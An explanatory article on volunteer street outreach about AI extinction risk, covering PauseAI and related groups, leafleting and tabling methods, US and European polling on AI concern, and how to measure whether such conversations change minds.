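# Leafleting, tabling and face-to-face conversations about AI extinction risk

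## What this outreach is and who does it

Street outreach about AI extinction risk means telling strangers, face to face, that advanced artificial intelligence might kill every human being. Volunteers do most of it. They hand out leaflets on busy pavements, sit behind tables on university campuses and hold conversations that last from a few seconds to 15 minutes or more. PauseAI, an international movement founded in 2023 that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, organises much of this outreach and has written most of the instructions for it.

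A volunteer who follows PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* might go alone to a public university campus for a couple of hours with at least 100 flyers and an A-frame sign. The volunteer sets the sign at their feet, catches the eye of someone walking past, holds out a flyer and asks, "Can I get you a flyer?" More people refuse than accept. Some refuse even though they agree with the sign, and a few people stop to talk. PauseAI's material for beginners includes the story of Nathan Metzger, an introvert with high social anxiety who felt physically ill at the thought of approaching people. Metzger needed about an hour to feel competent, and then unexpectedly started having fun. PauseAI chose the story to encourage people, so it is poor evidence of how first outings usually go, but it does show that the work requires little equipment or permission from a head office.

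### Leafleting, tabling, canvassing and deep canvassing

Leafleting, which PauseAI calls flyering, is the briefest of these activities. A volunteer asks a passer-by one question and offers a leaflet. The exchange lasts a few seconds, and any reading happens later, out of the volunteer's sight.

In tabling, volunteers set up a table with leaflets and a sign, then wait for curious or annoyed passers-by to come over. PauseAI suggests a sign that reads "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind." The conversation lasts as long as both sides want. PauseAI Phoenix's *Tabling to Fight AI Risk (ASU Tempe Campus)* is an invitation to one such session at Arizona State University. Because visitors choose to approach the table, they are likely to differ from the people who walk by.

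In canvassing, volunteers approach people at their doors or in the street to talk about a candidate or an issue. To the person answering the door, it feels like an interruption. A stranger follows a short script, often asks them to vote or sign something, and leaves within a few minutes. Many people never come to the door. Campaigners use "contact rate" to mean the share of people they try to reach who talk with them.

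Deep canvassing starts the same way, but the conversation is slower and often takes about ten minutes. The canvasser asks what the person thinks and why, without judging the answer, and they exchange stories from their own lives that relate to the issue. The resident may do much of the talking. Evidence about one of these activities does not necessarily apply to another, because being listened to for ten minutes is a very different experience from being offered a leaflet for three seconds.

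### The argument in brief

A volunteer might put the case like this. AI already writes people's emails and does some customer service jobs, and it is improving fast. The companies developing it want to build systems more capable than any human and expect to do so within years. Nobody knows how to control such a system. If one pursued a goal its makers never intended, people might be unable to stop it, and humanity could lose control of its future or die out. Governments should therefore halt the most advanced projects until somebody works out how to make them safe.

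That version draws on the sample speech in PauseAI's local organising guide and on the group's *Core messaging and talking points*, a manual for its spokespeople. The speech includes "human disempowerment or extinction" as a possible outcome, but these are two different things. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control to machines. AI extinction risk, strictly speaking, is only the possibility that everyone dies.

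Experts disagree about the argument. In 2023 a large group of AI researchers and company leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, has dismissed such fears as greatly exaggerated. A sceptic can doubt that companies will build such systems soon or that control will prove so difficult, or can accept both claims and still doubt that a loss of control would kill everyone. Volunteers sometimes read too much into the signatures, because a person can think a risk small and still rank it as a priority. One line that PauseAI recommends for street outreach presents volunteers as messengers who bring expert opinion about AI to a public that hasn't heard it, which leaves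 out the disagreement among experts.

### The organisations

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, at first as little more than a Discord chat server. Individual volunteers then started groups in their own countries, often by handing out flyers. By mid-2026 the movement was active in over 15 countries and had thousands of supporters and volunteers. PauseAI's undated organising guide says there are volunteers in "dozens of cities".

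Volunteers range from people who hand out flyers on one free Saturday to people who interrupt their education for the work. Laiba Rehman, profiled in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* in October 2026, has put her astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester on hold to try to prevent AI from causing human extinction, which she thinks could happen within two years. She has leafleted, run media campaigns and given public presentations for PauseAI.

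Protest turnout, a rough measure of how many people will give up an afternoon for the cause, has grown steeply from a very low base. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a British chapter that began the year with one organiser running it largely alone, when its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Within about twelve months the chapter had held two conferences, gathered the signatures of 63 UK politicians on an open letter and helped organise a London march in February 2026 that drew about 300 people, then the largest AI safety protest anywhere. A march in San Francisco the following month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that by 21 November 2026 PauseAI could assemble around 1,000 people at a single rally.

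PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach, though many people confuse the two because they share a name. On an undated fundraising page, it reports more than 50 local groups founded across 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers, and over 5,000 calls and emails to them. Its recruitment notice describes local leaders as part-time volunteers who work 5 to 10 hours a week. If all 50 groups had one active leader each, the leaders would together work 250 to 500 hours a week, equivalent to roughly six to twelve full-time jobs across the country. The real figure could be higher, since leaders recruit helpers, or lower, since some groups may no longer meet.

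University AI safety groups overlap only partly with street campaigning. The Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia, for example, opened its autumn 2026 term with a free dinner for interested students and took applications for introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy. Its members mostly study the subject and prepare for careers in research or government. A group like this is an obvious next step for a student who has just had a long conversation at a table.

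Humans in Control is newer and focuses more narrowly on the United States. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and in August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over as executive director. It plans to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election, focusing on states that vote early in the primaries. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. The main activity so far is the community presentation, which requires more of an audience than a leaflet does, and the organisation scheduled a national day of presentations for 14 November 2026. Its volunteers talk about jobs, child safety and surveillance as well as loss of control. The organisation has published no membership figure, and its staff wrote in the second half of 2026 that it was too early to know whether volunteers would stay and build teams that could last without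 close supervision.

*Get Involved*, the entry page of an online AI outreach playbook, sorts outreach into seven "modes" by what each requires of a volunteer. The lightest is a conversation with someone the volunteer meets. Standing with a sign takes 15 to 30 minutes, and placing printed materials around town or hosting a small discussion takes an hour or two. A staffed booth at a public event takes half a day and needs a designated city lead. Contact with institutions takes a varying amount of time, and people can share material online whenever they like. Volunteers need not believe in existential risk themselves. They open by describing AI safety policy as a nonpartisan topic that gets little local coverage, and they must not debate anyone, whereas a table with a "Change my mind" sign invites debate.

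These organisations give figures for groups, meetings, calls and crowds, but not for leaflets handed out or strangers spoken to, so the amount of street outreach on AI extinction risk is unknown even to within a factor of ten. There is little money for this work. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates has a stake in this claim, having founded one of the groups, and the organisations themselves wrote most of the summaries in that survey of the field.

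Some people who take the extinction risk seriously would prefer this work to stay small. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the AI safety community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects a broad movement to drop extinction in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to general audiences, wants "regular people, going into their own communities and talking about this stuff". Whether conversations with strangers can build a movement is an empirical question, separate from Leicht's worry about what a movement would do once it exists.

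### How to tell whether a conversation changed anything

PauseAI introduces tabling by describing one-on-one persuasion as "one of the most direct ways to have an impact". Even a volunteer's honest impressions are not enough to tell whether this causal claim is true.

In an invented example, a volunteer at a campus table asks 40 students whether AI extinction is a serious danger, talks with each of them for ten minutes, and then asks again. Sixteen say yes before the talk and 24 say yes after it, so eight people, a fifth of the group, seem to have changed their minds.

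But other things could also have changed the students' answers. Each student had just spent ten minutes with a friendly person standing next to a sign about human extinction, and some will have said yes the second time to be agreeable. Researchers call it a demand effect when people guess what the questioner wants to hear and adjust their answers. Other students had never considered the question before and would have moved towards a different answer after ten minutes of talk about anything. At a real table, bored or hostile people also tend to leave before the second question, which further distorts the comparison.

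Suppose the volunteer had also spoken with 40 other students for ten minutes each about recycling, asking the same question about AI before and after, and that the number saying yes rose from 16 to 22. That would account for most of the apparent success. After the AI talk 60% say yes, compared with 55% after the recycling talk, so the best estimate of the AI talk's effect is 5 percentage points. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. The same difference is also a rise of about 9 percent, since 5 is about 9 percent of 55, and readers who confuse the two measures can badly misjudge a result.

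This comparison is fair only if chance decided who heard which talk. A volunteer free to choose would steer curious students towards the AI talk. In a randomised trial, a coin toss or a computer makes the choice, so curious, hurried and already worried people end up in both groups in similar proportions. Luck still matters when groups are small, and it could easily produce a gap of two students in 40. Researchers therefore report a range of effects that fit their data, usually as a 95% confidence interval. If the range includes zero, the trial leaves open whether the conversation worked.

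The recycling chat is a placebo conversation, and it is most useful in door-to-door canvassing. If canvassers knock on 1,000 doors, 100 people might answer. If nobody visits the 1,000 homes in the comparison group, researchers can't tell which residents there would have answered. They have to compare all the homes in each group, so a 5-point effect on the people who talked shrinks to half a point. If canvassers also visit the comparison homes to talk about an unrelated topic, about 100 people answer there too. Researchers can compare the two groups of 100 directly because everyone in them opened the door before knowing the subject.

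Many trials ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, and the scales differ from one trial to the next. To put the results on a common footing, researchers use the standardised effect, d:

d = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If worry about AI extinction averages 5.2 out of 10 after the real conversation and 5.0 after the placebo, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then d is 0.2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.08. If answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person is then at about the 53rd percentile of the comparison group, where the 50th would mean no effect. With a d of 0.5, that person would be at about the 69th. Because d doesn't measure how long an effect lasts, researchers have to question the same people again weeks or months later to find out.

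## Deciding what an outing is meant to change

Before volunteers measure whether an outing changed anything, they have to decide what it should change. A volunteer at a campus table might want passers-by to hear of AI extinction risk for the first time (awareness) or to think the danger is real (belief). The volunteer might want people to rank it higher among the problems they care about (salience) or to back a particular law (policy support). Or the volunteer might want people to do something, such as join a group or write to a representative (action).

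Achieving one of these aims doesn't always lead to the next, and an outing can achieve a later one without the earlier ones. A student can hear the argument for the first time and think it's nonsense. Someone who has never thought about extinction can support a safety law because they distrust technology companies. And plenty of people think AI will probably end humanity but still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

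| Aim | Outing that suits it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Leafleting where many people pass | How many people can describe the concern in their own words a week later |
| Belief | Long conversations with people who doubt the risk | How likely they think extinction is, against a comparison group |
| Salience | Repeated contact, starting from a problem the person already has | How many people name AI unprompted, weeks later, when asked what matters most |
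| Policy support | A conversation about one proposal and its costs | Support for that proposal, in a question that states the costs |
| Action | Short conversations that end with a request | Meetings attended and letters sent |

There seem to be no trials of street outreach on AI risk, so these pairings are based on reasoning about how much time each change is likely to need.

Time spent on one aim leaves less for another. In two hours, a volunteer who wants to change beliefs might have twelve ten-minute conversations and collect no email addresses. Another could ask everyone who passes whether they worry about AI, talk for a minute with those who say yes, and invite them to a meeting. Anyone who judged both outings by sign-ups would call the first a failure, but sign-ups don't measure whether the twelve people changed their minds.

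Salience is particularly hard to measure because someone standing beside a pile of AI leaflets will tend to mention AI when a volunteer asks which problems matter most. Somebody else has to ask the question later, in a survey that doesn't mention AI first.

### What Americans told pollsters in late 2026

The most recent polling on extinction is from the United States, where Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked adults in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

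The first two groups make up 73% of adults, but "could potentially" covers people who think the threat is remote. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if a small risk counts. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Much of the concern a volunteer meets will therefore be about what people do with AI, rather than about AI that nobody controls, which is the subject of the standard argument for extinction risk.

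AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast (76% to 54%). People can hold this view for reasons that have little to do with extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was job losses and who could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night.

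Roser compared five surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, though wording made a large difference. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. All five surveys measure attitudes to AI in general, so they don't separate people who hate chatbots from people who expect AI to kill them.

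All five pollsters randomly selected either their respondents or the panels they drew them from. Roser left out the many polls of online panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its own randomly chosen panel and got 3%.

Much of the rise in general concern about AI happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited went from 38% to 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). It has stayed within two points of 52% since. Opinion about the pace of AI also looks steady. In February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), close to AP-NORC's 64% in September.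 The comparison is rough because Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose.

### How AI ranks against other problems

Most people say they are worried about AI when asked about it, but few mention it when asked what matters most to them. The clearest figures are in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

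If 27% think extinction likely, and 25% think so but don't rank AI among their top two issues, then only about 2% both expect extinction and rank AI that highly. That is roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction, compared with about 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding could put the 7% anywhere from about 4% to 11%, and "top two" is a strict test, since someone's third most important issue still matters to them. Even so, people who think AI will probably wipe out humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue, so a volunteer who convinces someone of the risk can't assume that person will start to prioritise it.

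The same gap appeared a year earlier and in other countries. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that people ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although around 60% in this and other polls said they were concerned about losing control of it.

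Rankings from the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections look similar. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's polling (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders report. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters also said lowering the cost of living should be one of the next Congress's highest priorities. These matching figures could easily mislead a campaigner, because people were rating goals for AI policy in the first question and living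 costs as one of many things Congress might do in the second.

Low salience matters because politicians have less reason to act on a worry that rarely decides a vote. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome, and they expect this to benefit the technology lobby. They are promoting a strategy of raising AI's salience through concerns such as jobs and children, but pollsters with no stake in that strategy also find that the public ranks AI low.

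An afternoon's outing probably can't do much to make AI a leading issue. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters and expert statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In the discussion accompanying Jain's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. Things people can see from home may also do so, since a poll cited by EconoTimes found that 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community.

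### Fewer people to convert, more to recruit

If 100 adults who match Quinnipiac's sample walk past a table, about 25 of them will not be concerned about the threat to human survival. That includes 11 who are not concerned at all and would probably be the hardest to persuade. Another 38 will already be very concerned. A volunteer who looks for doubters to argue with can therefore persuade at most 25 people, and misses the chance to ask the 38 who are already very concerned to do something.

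Passers-by won't match a national sample, and local politics could change the numbers a good deal. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the exact levels should be treated with some caution. A volunteer may find few people left to convert on a liberal campus, but could still find that most people in a conservative town aren't worried about this danger.

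How many people are left to persuade also depends on what an outing is trying to persuade them of. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned, while Jain found that 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely. The two polls asked different groups different questions, but the wide gap suggests that many people worry about AI extinction without expecting it. If the aim is to convince people that extinction is likely, most of the public still needs persuading. However, Jain's figures show little sign that convincing them would make them care more about AI when they vote.

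Policy is a more promising subject for persuasion, provided volunteers pick the right policy. When Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, 86% were in favour and 9% against, so a volunteer arguing for such standards would find few people to persuade. PauseAI wants a halt, which has less support. Offered four views on what US companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. PauseAI's best prospects for persuasion are probably the 47% who chose to slow down. They already want something done, so a conversation with them can go straight to why slowing down might not be enough.

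Awareness of the risk is harder to assess. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. That doesn't show how many had heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction before a pollster asked about it. A question about concern can't show this either, because it introduces the idea to anyone who hasn't come across it. An outing may therefore still have a lot to teach people who already say they are worried.

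### Are the answers shallow?

All of this assumes that poll answers reflect real concern, and a sceptic could reasonably object that people can tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" about human survival without any commitment. Some people inside the movement agree. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, posted in early 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people concerned about AI risk debate strategy, argues that the public sees AI as an existential threat only when somebody directs its attention to the question. According to the post, most people think AI is just chatbots, running on code that programmers wrote by hand and fully understand.

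A fair amount of evidence supports the sceptic. If people who expected extinction had thought hard about what it meant, more of them would presumably rank AI among their top issues. Support for policies can be vague too. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, pointed out in the discussion of Jain's poll that people who favour a universal basic income might have $15,000 in mind, or $50,000. The split that YouGov found is also suspicious, because liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023 but 17 points apart three years later. Politics probably wouldn't have come to matter so much if people were judging only the technical argument. Some of them may be taking cues from politicians and commentators they trust.

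On the other hand, random answers wouldn't lean the same way in survey after survey, as the answers in Roser's comparison do. The Pew Research Center trend has barely moved in three years, and Quinnipiac's respondents backed safety standards even when the question mentioned slower development. Many people could still be changing their answers while the totals stay steady, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A pollster would have to survey the same people again to find out how many had changed.

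The worry is probably real but shallow. Most people lean towards concern when asked, but few have thought about it enough to defend the view in an argument or give up an evening for it. This makes recruitment harder than you would expect from the 38% figure, but it doesn't much strengthen the case for trying to change people's minds, because someone who already leans towards worry gains little from hearing that AI might be dangerous. They may need a reason to think about it for longer, or something specific to do. Volunteers can test how deep the concern goes by making a small request early in the conversation. If a person claims to be terrified but won't take a leaflet, their concern is probably shallow, though some people refuse whatever strangers offer them.

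### Inform, persuade or recruit

The available guides give volunteers conflicting advice about what they are there to do. PauseAI tells people who hand out leaflets, "Aim to inform, not to persuade." It reasons that many people would be concerned if they knew more, and that many already are but don't know what to do about it. The volunteer's job is to find these people and invite them to join. If a passer-by raises a concern that seems too mild, the volunteer should agree and build on it, since PauseAI welcomes anyone who wants a pause.

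For tabling, PauseAI favours one-on-one persuasion, though its instructions also mention raising awareness and recruiting members. They advise volunteers to ask what visitors know and think about AI before making the case. The *Get Involved* playbook has a no-debate rule. Volunteers are supposed to tell sceptics that they aren't there to convince anyone, only to make sure people know the issue exists, and to give anyone who wants to argue a link to a short overview. The playbook's stated purpose is to raise awareness, let people form their own views and collect real questions so that organisers can improve the message.

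Some of the conflict comes from the guides addressing different settings. Nobody can change a stranger's mind in the three seconds it takes to hand over a leaflet, so it makes sense to tell leafleters not to try. The guides do conflict over how to treat a sceptic who is willing to stay for ten minutes. A "Change my mind" table is meant for that person. The leafleting advice allows a volunteer to leave a conversation that isn't making progress, and the playbook would have them avoid the argument altogether.

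*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* gives one reason to be careful with that sceptic. Drawing on a paper about public opinion, it argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and on the first attempt. A failed attempt leaves them knowing more and harder to persuade next time. If this is true, a clumsy argument at a table could be worse than no conversation. The post applies the same reasoning to protests, which might make a fringe group people's first encounter with the issue.

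Commenters on the post disagreed, mostly by giving examples. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that has worked to inform the public about such risks since 2021, accepted that activism won't succeed until the public is informed, but thought groups like PauseAI were helping to inform it. Another commenter called the fear of backfire baseless and thought big protests could only grow out of small ones. A third, however, had taken part in German protests that were large almost from the start.

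The post also describes public opinion on AI as largely unformed, which was doubtful even then. Pew Research Center had found about half of Americans more concerned than excited in both 2023 and 2024. The case for informing people first is weaker when so many already lean towards concern.

The polls support the leafleting advice for an ordinary afternoon among strangers. Volunteers can first ask people whether they worry about AI, then spend most of their time on those who say yes and ask them to do something. "Change my mind" tables better suit volunteers who enjoy argument and are willing to judge the day by whether they changed beliefs, because the sign attracts people who disagree. By banning debate, the playbook protects inexperienced volunteers from arguments they can't win, but its standard replies offer a link at most, so someone who was already worried may leave without being invited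 to anything.

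## Choosing a place and setting up

Volunteers need a crowd to hand out leaflets, and people with time to stop if they hope to persuade or recruit. PauseAI thinks public university campuses offer both. They have outdoor areas open to anyone, and their paths fill at predictable hours with curious people who may have nothing urgent to do. PauseAI also lists outdoor malls, busy pavements and parks, with a question mark after each.

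The outreach playbook favours art walks, flea markets, farmers markets and festivals. *Mode 3*, its page on staffed booths, recommends events with "mixed demographics and browsing posture", meaning that all sorts of people come and most are already wandering from stall to stall. Volunteers can expect to pay $25 to $75 for a booth.

Freshers' fairs, where new students look round the university's clubs, can produce far more email addresses. *Optimizing Activities Fairs* is a guide for student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to the guide, the Oxford group got about 2,500 sign-ups in autumn 2018, when it paid roughly £400 extra for a stall six tables long, while many other groups have trouble reaching 100. But students at these fairs give out their addresses freely, and the guide notes that a very large share unsubscribe after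 the first email.

All this advice comes from organisers' experience. The closest thing to a comparison of places is an unplanned one in *Our clubs day tabling went well and wasn't that effective*, where Tom describes a three-day stall run by an effective altruism group in Wellington, New Zealand. The group collected 16 and 20 email addresses on the first two days, then moved to a different campus and collected one on the third. The change of campus probably explains most of the drop, though a single bad day is weak evidence.

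None of these guides suggests going door to door, which is slow but reaches people who never visit a campus or market. Someone recruiting for a student group may not need to do it in person at all. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by the founders of a group at the University of British Columbia, reports that department newsletters worked better than every other kind of outreach.

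PauseAI suggests that volunteers look for the busiest spot when they arrive, since a short move might double the number of leaflets they hand out. It also warns against moving every five minutes. Counting passers-by for two minutes in each of two places would settle most decisions about whether to move.

### Leaflets, helpers and the first sentence

PauseAI recommends leafleting for at least a couple of hours because beginners need time to get comfortable. Since most people refuse, handing out its recommended 100 leaflets in two hours would take over 200 offers, or more than one every 36 seconds. Few people could keep that up while also holding conversations, so 100 should be plenty for one person. *Mode 3* recommends 100 to 250 for a booth with two to four staff. Double-sided colour printing can cost about $1 a sheet, and PauseAI suggests single-sided leaflets for anyone who can't afford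 that.

Some people refuse leaflets on principle. *Perceptions of Handbills as a Promotional Medium* (2005), a telephone survey of 240 people by researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University, classed 27.5% as people who do not accept handbills. This is compatible with PauseAI's experience, because people who sometimes take leaflets may still refuse most of them.

PauseAI prefers "Can I get you a flyer?" to "Can I give you a flyer?" as an opening line because it thinks "get" sounds like a favour. For someone who looks especially agreeable, it suggests using "give" and speaking more softly, as if asking permission. Neither wording seems to have been tested, but there is good evidence on whether to speak at all.

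For *Avoiding the Ask* (2011), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman placed Salvation Army bell-ringers outside a supermarket near Boston for four days in December 2009, covering either one or both of its two main doors. Some bell-ringers stayed silent and avoided eye contact. Others tried to catch each shopper's eye, wished them a merry Christmas and said, "Please give today." Speaking raised the number of givers and the total donated by 45% to 69%. But when a bell-ringer who spoke stood at only one door, between 26% and 33% of the shoppers who would have used that door avoided it, while hardly anyone avoided a silent bell-ringer.

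The researchers acknowledged flaws in the experiment. They had overlooked a third door, round the corner, that shoppers were using. They counted 17,622 people passing through the doors but had only 16 blocks of time to compare, and the original design included no period without bell-ringers. They are confident in the result partly because a later replication also found avoidance.

People may avoid a volunteer with leaflets less than a Salvation Army fundraiser because the leaflets are free, or more because they know the Salvation Army and have never heard of PauseAI. Still, a volunteer who speaks will probably hand out more leaflets than one who stands silently beside a sign. In PauseAI's experience, most people who would happily take a leaflet won't ask for one.

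PauseAI says that two volunteers can split up to cover more ground or set up a table together. In the experiment, adding a bell-ringer at the second door nearly doubled the number of givers when both bell-ringers were silent, and raised it by 65% to 80% when both spoke. Splitting up is therefore the better choice for two people who only want to reach as many strangers as possible. A table makes longer conversations easier, and each volunteer has company when nobody stops.

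An A-frame sign lets people decide whether to come over. At a normal walking pace, someone 20 feet (6 metres) away will reach the sign in four or five seconds, which is enough time to read one short sentence. PauseAI recommends thick markers, large letters and little text for protest signs, and that advice also works here.

### Three ways to run a table

| | "Change my mind" table | Playbook booth | Ballot table |
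|---|---|---|---|
| What people see | "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind." | "Would you trust AI to run your city?" | Labelled jars and coloured ping-pong balls |
| Seating | Chairs for every volunteer | No chairs behind the table | No fixed rule |
| How it starts | Volunteer asks what the visitor knows and thinks about AI | Volunteer asks a scripted question | Visitor votes, then discusses the choice |
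| What visitors take away | A leaflet | A card with a scannable code | Perhaps a borrowed book |
| What volunteers keep | Video to share online | Counts and a written report | Vote totals |

The "Change my mind" sign in PauseAI's tabling instructions conflicts with the group's leafleting guide, which warns that mentioning extinction at the start can put people off. Both could be right, because a leafleter needs a quick yes from many people, while volunteers at a table can have a good afternoon with a dozen visitors who want to argue. Chairs at the table suit long conversations, but they also let volunteers sit back and wait.

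The playbook's booth is designed for beginners to run. Its main question has to be readable from 20 feet, the table must be free of clutter, and each volunteer carries the script on a laminated card. The volunteer asks whether the visitor would trust an AI system with a city's zoning, emergency response and budgets, which anyone can answer without knowing much about AI. If the visitor engages, the volunteer says that AI is advancing faster than the policies that govern it, then offers a card linking to a two-minute overview. However, the script never mentions extinction, so a visitor could leave without learning that anyone fears AI could cause it.

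*Mode 3* bans chairs because a standing volunteer looks more approachable. A commenter on *Optimizing Activities Fairs* stood in front of the table, slightly to one side, which was much better for intercepting people but annoyed the fair's staff. Nobody appears to have compared sitting with standing.

There is more reason to doubt the scannable cards. At the Wellington stall, very few people signed up with their phones when they could type their details into a laptop, and Tom thinks the laptop probably increased sign-ups. *Optimizing Activities Fairs* advises against any printed material, because people take it and leave without giving their contact details. That advice makes sense for a stall meant to collect contact details, but not for one meant to inform people who won't join.

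The playbook's most useful feature may be its after-action report. Volunteers log notable conversations, count leftover materials and file the report within seven days. The playbook's metrics also include how many people scan the code, how many ask about volunteering and how many conversations last at least 30 seconds. The figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, but organisers can use them to compare events, which they can't do from volunteers' memories alone.

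A ballot table gives people an easy way to start interacting with volunteers. gergo, an organiser who has tried it for AI safety, set out jars for three topics and invited people to drop a ping-pong ball into the one they thought most important. A volunteer then used a printed explainer to talk about the visitor's choice. gergo later thought four or five options would have been better. Visitors to the Wellington stall voted with pasta shells, and the group split a $100 donation among four charities according to the result. Tom thinks the activity helped shy people because they could come over without having to start a conversation. Tom estimates from memory that the stall had 1-to-5-minute interactions with about 200 people, and that few of them left straight after voting.

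### The vote at Bilkent University

An AI safety group held a vote like this at a philosophy festival at Bilkent University in Ankara on 27 September 2025. Each participant had one vote on the question "What do you think is the greatest danger of AI?" The group published the results in *We Were at Saturday's Bilkent Philosophy Festival* (2025).

| Danger | Votes | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 93 | 27% |
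| Concentration of power or inequality | 85 | 25% |
| Unemployment | 47 | 14% |
| Surveillance | 46 | 13% |
| Loss of control | 44 | 13% |
| Other | 27 | 8% |

Loss of control, the option closest to AI extinction risk, came last among the five named dangers. Only three votes separated it from unemployment, so the bottom three were practically tied. A single vote also leaves out second choices, and someone who picked misuse may have been nearly as worried about losing control. The lead for misuse does fit Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own.

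The vote is nearly worthless as a measure of Turkish opinion, because the voters were people at a philosophy festival who chose to visit an AI booth. It is more useful to people staffing future booths. About seven in eight visitors named a worry other than loss of control, so a volunteer who wanted to talk about extinction would usually have had to start from that worry instead. The group did not publish how many voters later joined anything.

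gergo, who had no stated part in the Bilkent booth, was unsure that tabling was worth the effort. People had told gergo that it works well at elite Western universities with freshers' fairs. In other settings, including the ones gergo had tried, it was "probably not the best use of time". gergo calls this a guess and gives no figures.

Other organisers' results support the doubt and suggest that it may apply more widely. Wellington's group ran a popular stall at a clubs' day and collected 37 email sign-ups, but only one new person came to its next workshop, and that person was already a friend of a member. A commenter on Tom's post reported that about 70 person-hours of tabling at four universities produced newsletter sign-ups but no new members. These were effective altruism groups, and AI may draw a different crowd. Oxford's experience suggests that a huge fair can produce enough addresses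 to make up for how few people follow through. A small group without such a fair should probably try tabling once or twice, count how many people come back, and be willing to stop if few do.

### Who never gets counted

PauseAI sees an advantage when people read the sign and keep away, because this saves volunteers energy. That is true if the aim is to recruit, but it is a problem when volunteers use their conversations to judge what the public thinks, because those conversations leave out the people who kept away.

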